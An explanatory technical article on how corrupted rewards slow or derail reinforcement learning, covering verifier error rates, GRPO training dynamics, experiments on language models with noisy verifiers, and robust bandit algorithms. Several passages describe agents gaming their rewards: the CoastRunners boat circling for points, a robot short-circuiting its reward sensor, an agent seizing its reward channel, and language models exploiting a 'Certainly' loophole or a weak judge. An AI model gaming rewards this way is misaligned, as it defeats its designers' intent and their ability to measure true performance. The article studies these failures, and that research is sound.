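# The sample-efficiency cost of robustness to corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning

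## What reward corruption is and how its cost is measured

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward for what it did, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. The reward is meant to reflect what the designers want, but it is often wrong, for example because a sensor fails, a test has a gap, or a game awards points for the wrong thing. Reward corruption is any difference between the reward the program receives and the reward that expresses what its designers intend, whatever the cause. Making a learner cope with corruption usually has drawbacks, the most obvious being that it needs more training data. Researchers disagree about how much more it needs, and about whether extra data can make up for the corruption at all.

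### How a reward changes behaviour

An agent is a program that acts on a world, called its environment. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each situation. The environment returns a reward after each action or at the end of an attempt, and the agent's goal is to maximize the total. A rollout is one complete attempt, such as a game of chess or an answer to a maths question. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, lists "trajectory" and "episode" as synonyms for rollout.

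Many methods use policy-gradient updates to improve the policy, which is a neural network with adjustable parameters. Training samples some rollouts, scores them, and adjusts the parameters so that the actions in high-scoring rollouts become more probable. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a win, the update makes every move of that game more probable, including the blunders. Blunders become less probable only over many games, because they occur more often in losses. To make the updates less noisy, most methods first subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score, from each rollout's score. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better than usual the rollout did.

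Nothing in the update checks whether a rollout deserved its score.

### True and observed reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

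In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) use this boat to distinguish true reward from observed reward. The true reward reflects what the designers intend, here a good result in the race. The observed reward is what the agent receives, here the points. The two agree on most routes, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero, and the agent loses every race. Circling is therefore a shortcut policy, meaning behaviour that earns high observed reward and low true reward.

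Circling the lagoon scores more points than the agent could by completing the course in the normal way, so a perfect learner with unlimited practice would circle too. The circling is therefore not a failure to learn. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make a task easier to learn, that changed which policy was optimal.

Everitt and colleagues treat other faults as the same problem. Their hypothetical examples include a house robot that gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor, and an agent that takes over the channel that delivers its reward. They also explain why the problem is harder than ordinary noise. Most methods tolerate a noisy reward if it is right on average, because the errors cancel as samples accumulate. In the lagoon, every sample errs in the same direction, so more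 laps don't reduce the average error.

### Regret and sample complexity

Theorists usually measure the damage as regret, the true reward that an agent loses over a period compared with the best policy. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, the best policy already knows the environment, including where the reward is corrupt:

regret after T rounds = (expected true reward of the best policy over T rounds) − (expected true reward of the agent over T rounds)

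Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 per round. An agent that earns 0.5 for 1,000 rounds and 0.9 from then on has a regret of 400, which stops growing after those 1,000 rounds. An agent that stays at 0.5 adds 0.4 to its regret every round and reaches 4,000 after 10,000 rounds.

Experimenters more often report something like sample complexity, the number of interactions or labelled outputs a learner needs to reach a given performance. With a target of 0.9, the agent that recovered needed about 1,000 rounds, while the agent that got stuck has no sample complexity to report because it never reached the target.

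Both measures use true reward, which the agent never receives, so the experimenter must have a way to compute it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies only tasks that have a correct checker, and uses arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Precise measurements of the harm from a flawed reward thus tend to come from tasks where the agent could have been trained on a correct one.

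### Automatic checkers and GRPO

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open recipe for refining such models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The older method trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer and used its predictions as the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a verifier, a program or model that scores each output automatically. The verifier may compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against unit tests. In looser uses of the term, it may be another language model acting as a judge. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 otherwise.

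RLVR studies commonly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a variant of it. The standard method before it had to train an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*) and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i, with observed reward rᵢ, is

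Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the core of the update that follows, without the restraints that practical versions add, as

change in parameters = η × average over the group of [Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)]

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is the output, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the policy gives it. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises the log of that probability fastest, and η is the step size. The update makes the output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

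Take a group of eight rollouts, three of which the verifier rewards. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, dividing by eight, is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of 0.625 ÷ 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each of the other five gets −0.375 ÷ 0.484 ≈ −0.77. (Some worked examples divide by seven instead, which gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

If the verifier wrongly accepted one of the three rewarded answers, that answer's advantage is still +1.29, and the update reinforces it as strongly as the two correct answers. If one of the five rejected answers was correct but the verifier failed to recognise its format, that answer's advantage is −0.77, so training makes a correct answer less likely. If all eight rollouts receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, which also happens with a perfect verifier when a prompt is too easy or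 too hard.

### Error rates and Youden's J

The wrong answer that got through is a false positive, and the right answer that the verifier rejected is a false negative. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the verifier rewards an output, given that the output is wrong. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the probability that it withholds the reward, given that the output is correct. Youden's index combines them:

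J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, the verifier rewards wrong outputs as often as correct ones, so its rewards carry no information about correctness. When J is negative, it rewards wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

The index matters because of a short piece of algebra. Let t be the true reward, 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the observed reward. A wrong output earns FPR on average. A correct output earns 1 − FNR on average. The gap between them is 1 − FNR − FPR, which is J, so a single line covers both cases:

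expected r, given t = FPR + J × t

The average of t over everything the policy writes is the policy's accuracy. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.7. A policy that is right 40 percent of the time gets an average observed reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.38. If its accuracy rises to 60 percent, its average observed reward rises to 0.52, so a true gain of 0.20 shows up as an observed gain of 0.14.

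The constant 0.1 is harmless by itself. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that subtracting the group's mean removes the constant and leaves a signal scaled down by J. This scaling is exact for variants that only subtract the mean; dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. Rad and colleagues base a theory of training on J.

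The identity assumes, however, that errors depend only on whether the output is correct. The verifier above might also accept any answer containing a certain phrase. If that phrase is rare at the start of training, J is still about 0.7 at that point. If the policy later learns to put the phrase in every answer, the FPR goes to 1, the FNR goes to 0, and J falls to 0, even though only the outputs have changed and the verifier has not. The observed reward is then 1 regardless of accuracy.

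### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Egashira and colleagues define an error as random if its probability depends on nothing about the prompt or output except whether the output is correct. In their experiments, they produce such errors by flipping rewards with a fixed probability, such as 20 percent, which the policy cannot change through what it writes.

A systematic error depends on a property of the prompt or the output. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares character strings, so it may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. If the answer key has the fraction, the checker marks every correct decimal wrong. A policy can learn to avoid this error by writing fractions.

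Exploitable errors are systematic false positives that a policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce them. In one of Egashira and colleagues' set-ups, the verifier rewards every output containing the word "Certainly". If a model already opens a few of its answers with that word, the verifier rewards those answers whether or not they are correct, and training makes the model use the word more often.

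Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as much as on the verifier, because training cannot reinforce an output that the model never produces. Some systematic false positives also offer little to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a checker that accepts answers that are off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more. To exploit this error, a model must nearly solve the problem, and it cannot choose to be given problems with answers that large.

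The distinction between random and systematic errors is not always clear. Some experimenters decide at random, once per question, whether to corrupt the reward, and apply that decision to every rollout for the question. Strictly, this error depends on the prompt, but Gupta and Joshi discuss it with the random errors. That seems reasonable, since the policy's choice of words cannot trigger it.

### Three things that "cost" can mean

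In studies of corrupted rewards, "cost" can mean that the learner needs more samples to reach the same result, or that it ends at a lower result however long it trains. It can also mean that the learner gets back to the clean result only with extra information, such as human-checked labels or verdicts from a slower and better verifier.

Knowing one of these measures gives little information about the others. In a hypothetical example, a model trained with a clean reward reaches 60 percent accuracy after 8,000 rollouts and 70 percent after 10,000, and levels off at 80 percent. With random errors in the reward, it needs 20,000 rollouts to reach 70 percent but still levels off at 80. With a different fault in the verifier, it reaches 60 percent after 7,000 rollouts but levels off at 65. The last verifier looks like the best of the three if sample complexity is measured at a target of 60 percent,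 but at a target of 70 percent its sample complexity is infinite because the model never reaches the target.

Training length also complicates the measurement. If the budget for a run with random errors runs out at 10,000 rollouts, the delay in learning lowers the final score, and nobody can tell from that score alone whether the model was learning slowly or had stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors, which mostly slow learning, lower final accuracy under a fixed budget.

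Extra information cannot be converted at a fixed rate into extra samples or lost final performance. A method that uses 2,000 expert labels to match the clean learning curve rollout for rollout needs no extra samples by the usual count, but whether it is practical depends on what experts charge and whether they can judge the task at all. Regret combines the losses from slow learning and poor final performance, but it leaves out the labels unless someone adds a penalty for them.

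The literature contains five competing views of these costs. Rad and colleagues argue that random errors only slow learning. As long as J is above zero, noise changes how fast a policy improves but not where it ends up. Theorists of adversarial corruption limit the total amount by which an adversary may alter the rewards to a corruption budget C, and calculate the cost of robustness from C. Egashira and colleagues give evidence that a policy that can trigger false positives may get worse the longer it trains, so that more of the same data does harm. Everitt and colleagues propose using a different kind of data, either scarce feedback known to be uncorrupted, or decoupled feedback, which concerns states or actions other than the agent's current ones. The same paper also explores optimizing less hard, for instance by having the agent choose at random among options that score well, which lowers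 the observed reward but reduces the agent's exposure to errors in it.

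## The view that random reward errors only slow learning

Rad and colleagues claim that, as long as J is above zero, random errors only slow learning, which would mean that more training can make up for a poor reward. They base this claim on an equation for how the share of wrong answers changes during GRPO training. The simplest version of the equation takes only a few steps to derive.

### An equation for the share of wrong answers

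Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in only two ways, one right and one wrong, and gives the wrong answer with probability p. One adjustable number, z, sets this probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Raising z makes the wrong answer more likely. Each rollout moves z by the step size η, times the rollout's advantage, times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. That gradient is 1 − p for the wrong answer and −p for the right one. The wrong answer comes up with probability p and the right one with probability 1 − p, so the average move is

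change in z = −η × p(1 − p) × [A(right) − A(wrong)]

where A(right) and A(wrong) are the average advantages of the two answers.

The verifier's errors affect only the term in square brackets. On average, a right answer earns J more than a wrong one, and GRPO divides that gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the term equals J ÷ σ.

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Putting the pieces together, and treating the sequence of updates as continuous time t, gives

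dp/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The standard deviation σ also depends on p. The verifier rewards a share q = 1 − FNR − J × p of rollouts, so σ = √(q(1 − q)).

Apart from J and the leading minus sign, every factor on the right is positive while p is between 0 and 1. The sign of J therefore decides the direction of training:

- If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model ends up always right.
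- If J is zero, p has no average tendency to move.
- If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it could do.

When J is above zero, the fall cannot stop at any value of p between 0 and 1, so noise changes the rate of learning but not its end point. J can also drift during training without changing the outcome, as long as it stays above zero by some margin.

Rad and colleagues extend the result to models with many right and many wrong ways of answering. The equation gains one positive factor, which depends on how concentrated the model's answers are within the right group and within the wrong group, but the sign of J still determines the direction. They also show that clipping, a standard limit on how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy, does not change the leading term when the steps are small.

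Even with a perfect verifier, however, p stays at exactly 1 if the model never produces a right answer to a prompt.

### How much slower

The delay depends on more than J. Late in training, when nearly every answer is right, the false-negative rate has a large effect on it because of the division by σ.

If the verifier rejects some fixed fraction of right answers, the rewards stay mixed however good the model becomes, and σ settles at √(FNR × (1 − FNR)), written σ₀ below. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the rewards become nearly unanimous as p falls. Then σ shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it enlarges the updates. Solving the equation for small p in the two cases gives

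p ≈ σ₀ ÷ (η × J × t), if FNR is above zero

p ≈ 4 ÷ (η² × J × t²), if FNR is zero

Halving the remaining share of wrong answers takes twice as long in the first case and about 1.4 times as long in the second.

With a clean reward (J = 1, no false negatives), the share of wrong answers falls to 1 percent at t = 20/η. At J = 0.5, the time depends on the type of error. It is about 28/η with only false positives, at a rate of 50 percent; about 87/η with both error rates at 25 percent (σ₀ = 0.433); and 100/η with only false negatives, at a rate of 50 percent.

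All three noisy verifiers have the same J, but they slow learning by factors ranging from 1.4 to 5. Rad and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. This is exact for GRPO variants that subtract the mean without dividing by σ, but it can be far from accurate for standard GRPO.

Early in training, the order reverses, and false positives slow learning more than false negatives do. When nearly every answer is wrong, a verifier without false positives rewards almost nothing, so a correct answer that does get rewarded has a large advantage, +2.65 if it is the only one rewarded in a group of eight. With false positives, wrong answers in the group are rewarded too, σ stays large, and the correct answer gets much less credit. At 1 percent accuracy and J = 0.5, accuracy grows about seven times faster with only false negatives than with only false positives.

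Integrating the full equation over each half of the journey shows the symmetry:

| Verifier | From 1% to 50% correct | From 50% to 99% correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 20/η | 20/η |
| False positives only, 50% | 108/η | 29/η |
| False negatives only, 50% | 29/η | 108/η |
| Both, 25% each | 96/η | 96/η |

The right-hand column differs slightly from the times above because the late-time formulas are approximations. A model that travels the whole distance takes about 136/η with either error alone, so neither is worse overall. Which error does more harm in a particular experiment depends on where the model starts and when the experimenter stops.

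If training stops early, slower learning results in a lower score. Suppose a run starts at 50 percent accuracy and stops at t = 20/η. It ends with 1 percent wrong answers if the reward is clean, and about 6 percent if both error rates are 25 percent. According to the equation, the run with errors would need roughly five times the training to reach 1 percent.

### A penalty that moves the end point

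Many training recipes add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a reference model, usually the one it started from. With this penalty, noise changes the final policy as well as the speed of learning, even in Rad and colleagues' theory.

The reward pushes p down with a force proportional to J ÷ σ, while the penalty pulls p back towards its value in the reference model, p_ref. The run settles where the two balance. With a penalty of strength β, and L(p) standing for log(p ÷ (1 − p)), the balance point in the two-answer case satisfies

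β × [L(p) − L(p_ref)] = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p(1 − p)

Suppose the reference model is right half the time and β is a tenth of η. Training with a clean reward then leaves the model wrong on about 7 percent of answers. With a verifier whose error rates are both 25 percent, the model ends up wrong on about 18 percent, and further training under the same settings does not lower that figure. Weakening the penalty moves both figures towards zero but lets the policy stray further from the reference.

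Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model, when they combined random flips with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. These losses are consistent with the equation, which predicts full recovery only without the penalty and with unlimited time. But they show that this prediction may be of little use to someone using an ordinary training setup.

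### Why a weak signal can need 1/J² as many samples

The equation describes the average update, as if every group of rollouts were infinitely large. A real run estimates that average from a few rollouts, and a low J makes the estimate much less reliable.

Consider the simpler problem of finding out which of two actions is better, by trying each one n times and comparing the average observed rewards. One action is always right and the other always wrong, so the expected gap is J. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, each has a rate of (1 − J)/2, and a single reward has variance (1 − J²)/4. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of √((1 − J²) ÷ 2n). For the comparison to come out the right way about 95 percent of the time, J has to be about 1.64 of these standard deviations, which requires

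n ≈ 1.35 × (1 − J²) ÷ J²

That is about 4 trials of each action at J = 0.5, 32 at J = 0.2 and 134 at J = 0.1. The normal approximation is rough at J = 0.5. Once J is small, halving it quadruples the number of trials, because averaging n rewards reduces their noise only by a factor of √n.

One-sided errors require fewer trials. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, a single rejection proves an action wrong, and the number of trials grows only as 1/J.

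With a fixed step size η far below J, the number of updates grows as 1/J, as in the mean-only version of the equation. The delay is about 1/(ηJ) updates, and thousands of small steps average out one another's noise. Over that many updates, the random pushes add up to a displacement of order √(η/J), which is negligible. If J is so low that the displacement matters, the experimenter has to cut η in proportion to J, and the number of updates then grows as 1/J². Larger groups also reduce the noise, but each update then needs more rollouts.

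A verifier with J = 0.7 and one with J = 0.05 both have a positive J, so "only slower" describes learning with either one, but the second may need several hundred times as many samples as the first.

### The Python experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with about three billion parameters, to write Python programs. They ran each program against unit tests and then flipped the verdict at random, independently for every rollout, at chosen false-positive and false-negative rates. Training lasted 1,410 update steps, or two passes through 10,239 problems, with groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. The scores below are the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent.

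| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The model still improves when the verifier misses 70 percent of correct programs, but a verifier slightly worse than chance destroys it.

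The size of the collapse in the last row is harder to explain. At the starting accuracy, the equation gives a drift several times slower at J = −0.1 than at J = 0.3, yet the model moved much further. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model writes longer answers, which hit the length limit and score zero even when they might have been correct. This would push the effective J below its nominal value.

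The evidence that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy is weaker. No noisy run caught up with the clean one. Accuracy rose throughout training at every positive J, which is consistent with all the runs converging to the same accuracy, but Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves end because they trained for only two passes through the data. The theory also covers only the prompts the model trains on. Even the clean run solved only a fifth of the held-out problems, so for noisy and clean training to end at the same held-out score, noise must also leave unchanged what the model generalises to new problems, which the equation doesn't include.

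The two rows at J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues read this as support for their late-time rates, but those rates imply the reverse, because the share of wrong answers falls faster, as 1/t², when there are no false negatives.

The equation's behavior at low accuracy may be a better explanation. At 12.8 percent accuracy, the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times faster with only false negatives than with only false positives, and the observed gains were 3.2 and 1.8 points, respectively. This explanation is an inference that Rad and colleagues don't propose. Its weakness is that the equation applies to each prompt separately, and an average of 12.8 percent may mix prompts that the model always solves with prompts that it never solves.

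Another possible explanation is the finite size of the groups. If all eight programs are wrong and the verifier's only errors are false negatives, all eight score zero and the group contributes nothing. With a false-positive rate of 0.7, about 94 percent of such groups get mixed scores and push the model in an arbitrary direction. If either explanation is right, false positives should do less relative harm on problems the model mostly solves. The measured difference is also small, at 1.34 points, or about eight of the 594 problems.

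### Flipping whole groups or single rollouts

Two verifiers with the same error rate can have different effects if their errors are grouped differently. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the language model Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. The reward was the fraction of tests that a program passed. Each time a prompt came up in their main experiment, there was a fixed probability that they inverted every test result for all 16 rollouts.

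The model still learned well with these errors. Its average score was 0.487 before training. Late in training, it was 0.890 with a clean reward, 0.884 with 20 percent of groups inverted, 0.870 with 30 percent, and 0.806 with 40 percent. The smaller differences are uncertain. At 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval extends from 2.9 points worse than the clean runs to 1.8 points better, and it leaves out the uncertainty from using only 90 validation problems.

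Plesner and colleagues explain the tolerance with a calculation. Inverting a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) × A, which has the correct sign whenever f is below one half. Its variance is 4f(1 − f) × A². Since J is 1 − 2f here, the ratio of this variance to the squared average is (1 − J²) ÷ J², the same expression as in the two-action problem. The ratio is 1.8 at 20 percent inversions, 5.3 at 30 percent and 24 at 40 percent. The jump from 5.3 to 24 fits the drop in the scores, but Plesner and colleagues didn't test whether it causes the drop.

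They also flipped results for individual rollouts. At a rate of 10 percent, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.864 when they inverted all the test results of randomly chosen rollouts, and 0.854 when they flipped single test results. Inverting whole groups at the same rate gave 0.891, compared with 0.900 for clean training. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did better with whole groups inverted than with either kind of error in individual rollouts. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

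The reason may lie in problems the model has already mastered. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, their scores are equal and the group has no effect on training. Inverting every score keeps them equal, but inverting only one gives that correct program an advantage of −3.75 and each of the others +0.25 (dividing by 15 in the standard deviation, as Plesner and colleagues' code does). The update then strongly discourages a correct program. These effects cancel on average over many groups, but they add noise, and they become more common as the model improves. Every design at 10 percent has J = 0.8, so J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning either.

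The set-up limits what the experiment can show about noise in general. Answers without a properly marked code block always received −0.25, a reward the experimenters never corrupted. Early on, the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, so some of its progress may come from learning to finish, for which it had a clean signal throughout. This would explain why scores still peaked at about 0.60 with half the groups inverted, where J is zero.

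Second, the experiment that varied false positives and false negatives separately can't show which is worse. For each group, the experimenters made one random decision per kind of error and applied it to the whole group. If exactly one of the two errors occurs, all the scores become equal and the group contributes nothing to training, whichever error it was. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal essentially unchanged.

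In a small check on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 0.540 before training to 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with rewards inverted in 30 percent of groups. Each setting had only one run, and the optimizer differed from the one used in the Python runs.

The results differed when Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model as judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. A judge's errors can depend on what the policy writes, so the equation's assumption no longer holds. Rising reward alongside falling accuracy is consistent with a policy exploiting its judge, but Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and don't identify any particular exploit.

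### Flipping 40 percent of the questions

The most striking evidence of tolerance to reward errors comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The study examined reward noise because models trained for tasks that are harder to check have to rely on imperfect reward models. By Gupta and Joshi's account, the researchers chose a fraction of maths questions at random and inverted the reward for every answer to those questions. They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, the method from which GRPO descends. With 40 percent of questions inverted, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85 percent when no rewards were inverted. At 50 percent, where J is zero, the model didn't learn.

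The noisy run thus achieved about 95 percent of the clean run's gain with an average J of only 0.2. If the same questions have inverted rewards throughout training, the two-answer equation can't explain this on its own, because J is −1 for those questions and the model's answers to them should get steadily worse. In that case, the model must be applying what it learns from the other 60 percent to the inverted questions. This plausibly happens because the correct rewards all favour the same habits of sound reasoning, while the inverted ones favour many unrelated mistakes.

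It is unclear how far the result extends beyond Qwen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes Lv and colleagues' noisy rewards among several methods that improve Qwen2.5 but do not transfer to Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models. Qwen models have improved even with entirely random rewards, so their improvement with noisy rewards is weak evidence that they learned much from those rewards.

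Gupta and Joshi also report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments with 30 percent of questions inverted. J is 0.4 at that rate, so learning should only have slowed. In Plesner and colleagues' Python runs, the same model's best scores stayed between 0.643 and 0.678 across the noise rates they tried, close to the 0.658 of clean training. But even with a clean reward, its score fell from 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training. A positive J means that the average update points in the right direction, but that may not be enough to keep training stable for a model this fragile.

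## The view that limited adversarial corruption has a calculable price

The equation for random errors assumes that nobody chooses where the errors fall. Learning theorists study errors chosen by an adversary who knows the agent's algorithm and its whole history. They prove an upper bound on the true reward the agent can lose under a given corruption budget C. The proof assumes nothing about the errors beyond that budget.

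Most of the results concern the multi-armed bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the situation never changes. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of K actions, called arms, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Every arm has a fixed average true reward. An arm's gap, Δ, is the difference between its average and that of the best arm, so each pull of a bad arm adds Δ to the regret. With clean rewards, good algorithms keep the regret from each bad arm to at most a constant times (log T) ÷ Δ. Because log T grows so slowly, they lose almost nothing per round over a long run.

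*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the version with an adversary. One of its examples is click fraud. A platform learns which ads people click on, and a competitor's bots repeatedly trigger one ad without clicking on it to make it look unpopular.

### Budgets, fractions and timing

Theorists measure the adversary's spending as

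C = sum over all rounds of (largest change to any arm's reward in that round)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, corrupting one round uses at most 1 unit of the adversary's budget. The adversary may spread the budget thinly over many rounds or use it all at the start.

Other work limits the fraction ε of corrupted samples instead. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) lets the adversary change rewards by any amount, but in at most a fraction ε of the first t iterations, for every t. At ε = 0.01, that allows one corrupted iteration in the first 100 and 1,000 in the first 100,000. This limit rules out the concentrated early attack that a fixed budget permits, but the number of corrupted samples can grow with the length of the run, eventually exceeding any fixed budget.

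The adversary's timing also matters. In most of the bandit models, the adversary commits to its changes before the agent picks an arm, knowing the probability of each arm but not which one will be drawn. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) uses the term "weak adversary" for this kind. Suppose the agent pulls the best arm at random about once in 100 rounds. An adversary who commits first must corrupt that arm's reward in about 100 rounds to affect one pull, and all of those changes count toward the total corruption, while an adversary who sees the choice first needs only one change. Randomness therefore gives no protection against the second adversary. An agent that follows a fixed rule is unprotected against both, because anyone who knows the rule can compute the next pull.

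### Why confidence bounds fail

Active arm elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, pulls all the arms in turn and tracks each arm's average reward. After n pulls of an arm, its confidence interval extends about √(log T ÷ n) to either side of the average, where T is the total number of rounds. Once two intervals no longer overlap, the algorithm permanently discards the arm with the lower one. The better-known Upper Confidence Bound algorithm uses similar intervals and pulls the arm with the highest upper bound. Lykouris and colleagues point out that both algorithms base most of their decisions on a short initial phase, so an adversary who corrupts that phase can control the rest of the run.

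Suppose two arms always give rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and an elimination algorithm runs for 100,000 rounds. With clean rewards, it discards the bad arm after 288 pulls of each, with a regret of about 115. If an adversary changes the good arm's reward to 0 on every pull, the good arm's confidence interval falls entirely below the bad arm's after 185 pulls of each, and the algorithm discards the good arm. By then the adversary has changed the rewards by a total of about 167 and can stop. The agent loses 0.4 in every remaining round, about 40,000 in all. A longer run doesn't help, because the algorithm never tries the good arm again.

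### Running fast and slow learners side by side

If the agent knows C, it can widen each interval by C ÷ n, as Lykouris and colleagues do, because a total corruption of C can move an average of n rewards by at most that amount. In the example, intervals widened for C = 167 protect the good arm and keep the regret to at most about 800, instead of 40,000. However, even when nobody attacks, the agent then needs about 1,490 pulls to discard the bad arm instead of 288, and its regret is about 600 instead of 115.

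Lykouris and colleagues avoid most of that loss by running two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round, the slow copy chooses with probability 1/C, and otherwise the fast copy does. Each copy learns only from its own rounds. The adversary cannot tell which copy will choose, so only about 1/C of the corruption reaches the slow copy, or about one unit in total. The slow copy can therefore use nearly ordinary confidence intervals. The fast copy must also discard any arm that the slow copy discards. If the fast copy has no arms left, the agent plays one that the slow copy still considers.

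When nobody attacks, running two copies roughly doubles the regret of running one. When an attack corrupts the fast copy's estimates, that copy can pull a bad arm about C times for every pull by the slow copy, until the slow copy discards the arm. Corruption therefore multiplies the ordinary regret. In the example, the slow copy needs at least 288 pulls of each arm and runs in one round out of 167, so it finishes after about 96,000 rounds, near the end of a 100,000-round run.

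An agent that doesn't know C can run about log₂ T copies, or layers, which is 17 for 100,000 rounds. Layer ℓ makes the choice with probability 2^(−ℓ), so layer 10 plays about once in 1,000 rounds. Whatever C turns out to be, some layer is slow enough to receive very little of the corruption. When it discards an arm, all the faster layers discard that arm as well. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most of the order of

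K × C × (sum of 1/Δ over the bad arms)

*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* carries the layers over to problems with a continuous range of arms.

### From a product to a sum

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removed the multiplication by 1/Δ. Its algorithm, BARBAR, divides the run into epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before, and never discards an arm. In every epoch, it pulls each arm about 1/(estimated gap)² times in random order, using gaps estimated from the previous epoch alone.

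The random order prevents the adversary from aiming at particular pulls. To shift an arm's estimate noticeably in an epoch of N rounds, the adversary has to spend a fixed share of N. The false estimate does most of its damage in the next epoch, after which the algorithm has fresh data. The damage is thus proportional to the spending, and the expected regret is at most of the order of

K × C + log²(KT) × (sum of 1/Δ over the bad arms)

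The factor K comes from an attack that Gupta and colleagues describe. The adversary corrupts the best arm's rewards for a whole epoch, so that every arm looks equally good. BARBAR then explores all of them thoroughly, which makes the next epoch K times as long. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) introduces BARBAT, an algorithm that fixes the length of every epoch in advance and gives the spare rounds to the arm that looked best. The adversary can no longer lengthen an epoch, so the corruption term falls from K × C to C. The agent doesn't need to know C or T.

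That bound assumes the agent can change its choices after every round. For agents that can do so only between M large batches, Hu and Chen's corruption term grows by a factor of T^(1/(M+3)), which is about 3 for seven batches and 100,000 rounds.

No algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of C. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two arms that give rewards of 0 and 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. This uses C units of corruption on average and makes the arms look identical, so even an agent that knows C can only guess, and it expects to lose C over those rounds. The agent can start learning which arm is better only after those 2C samples.

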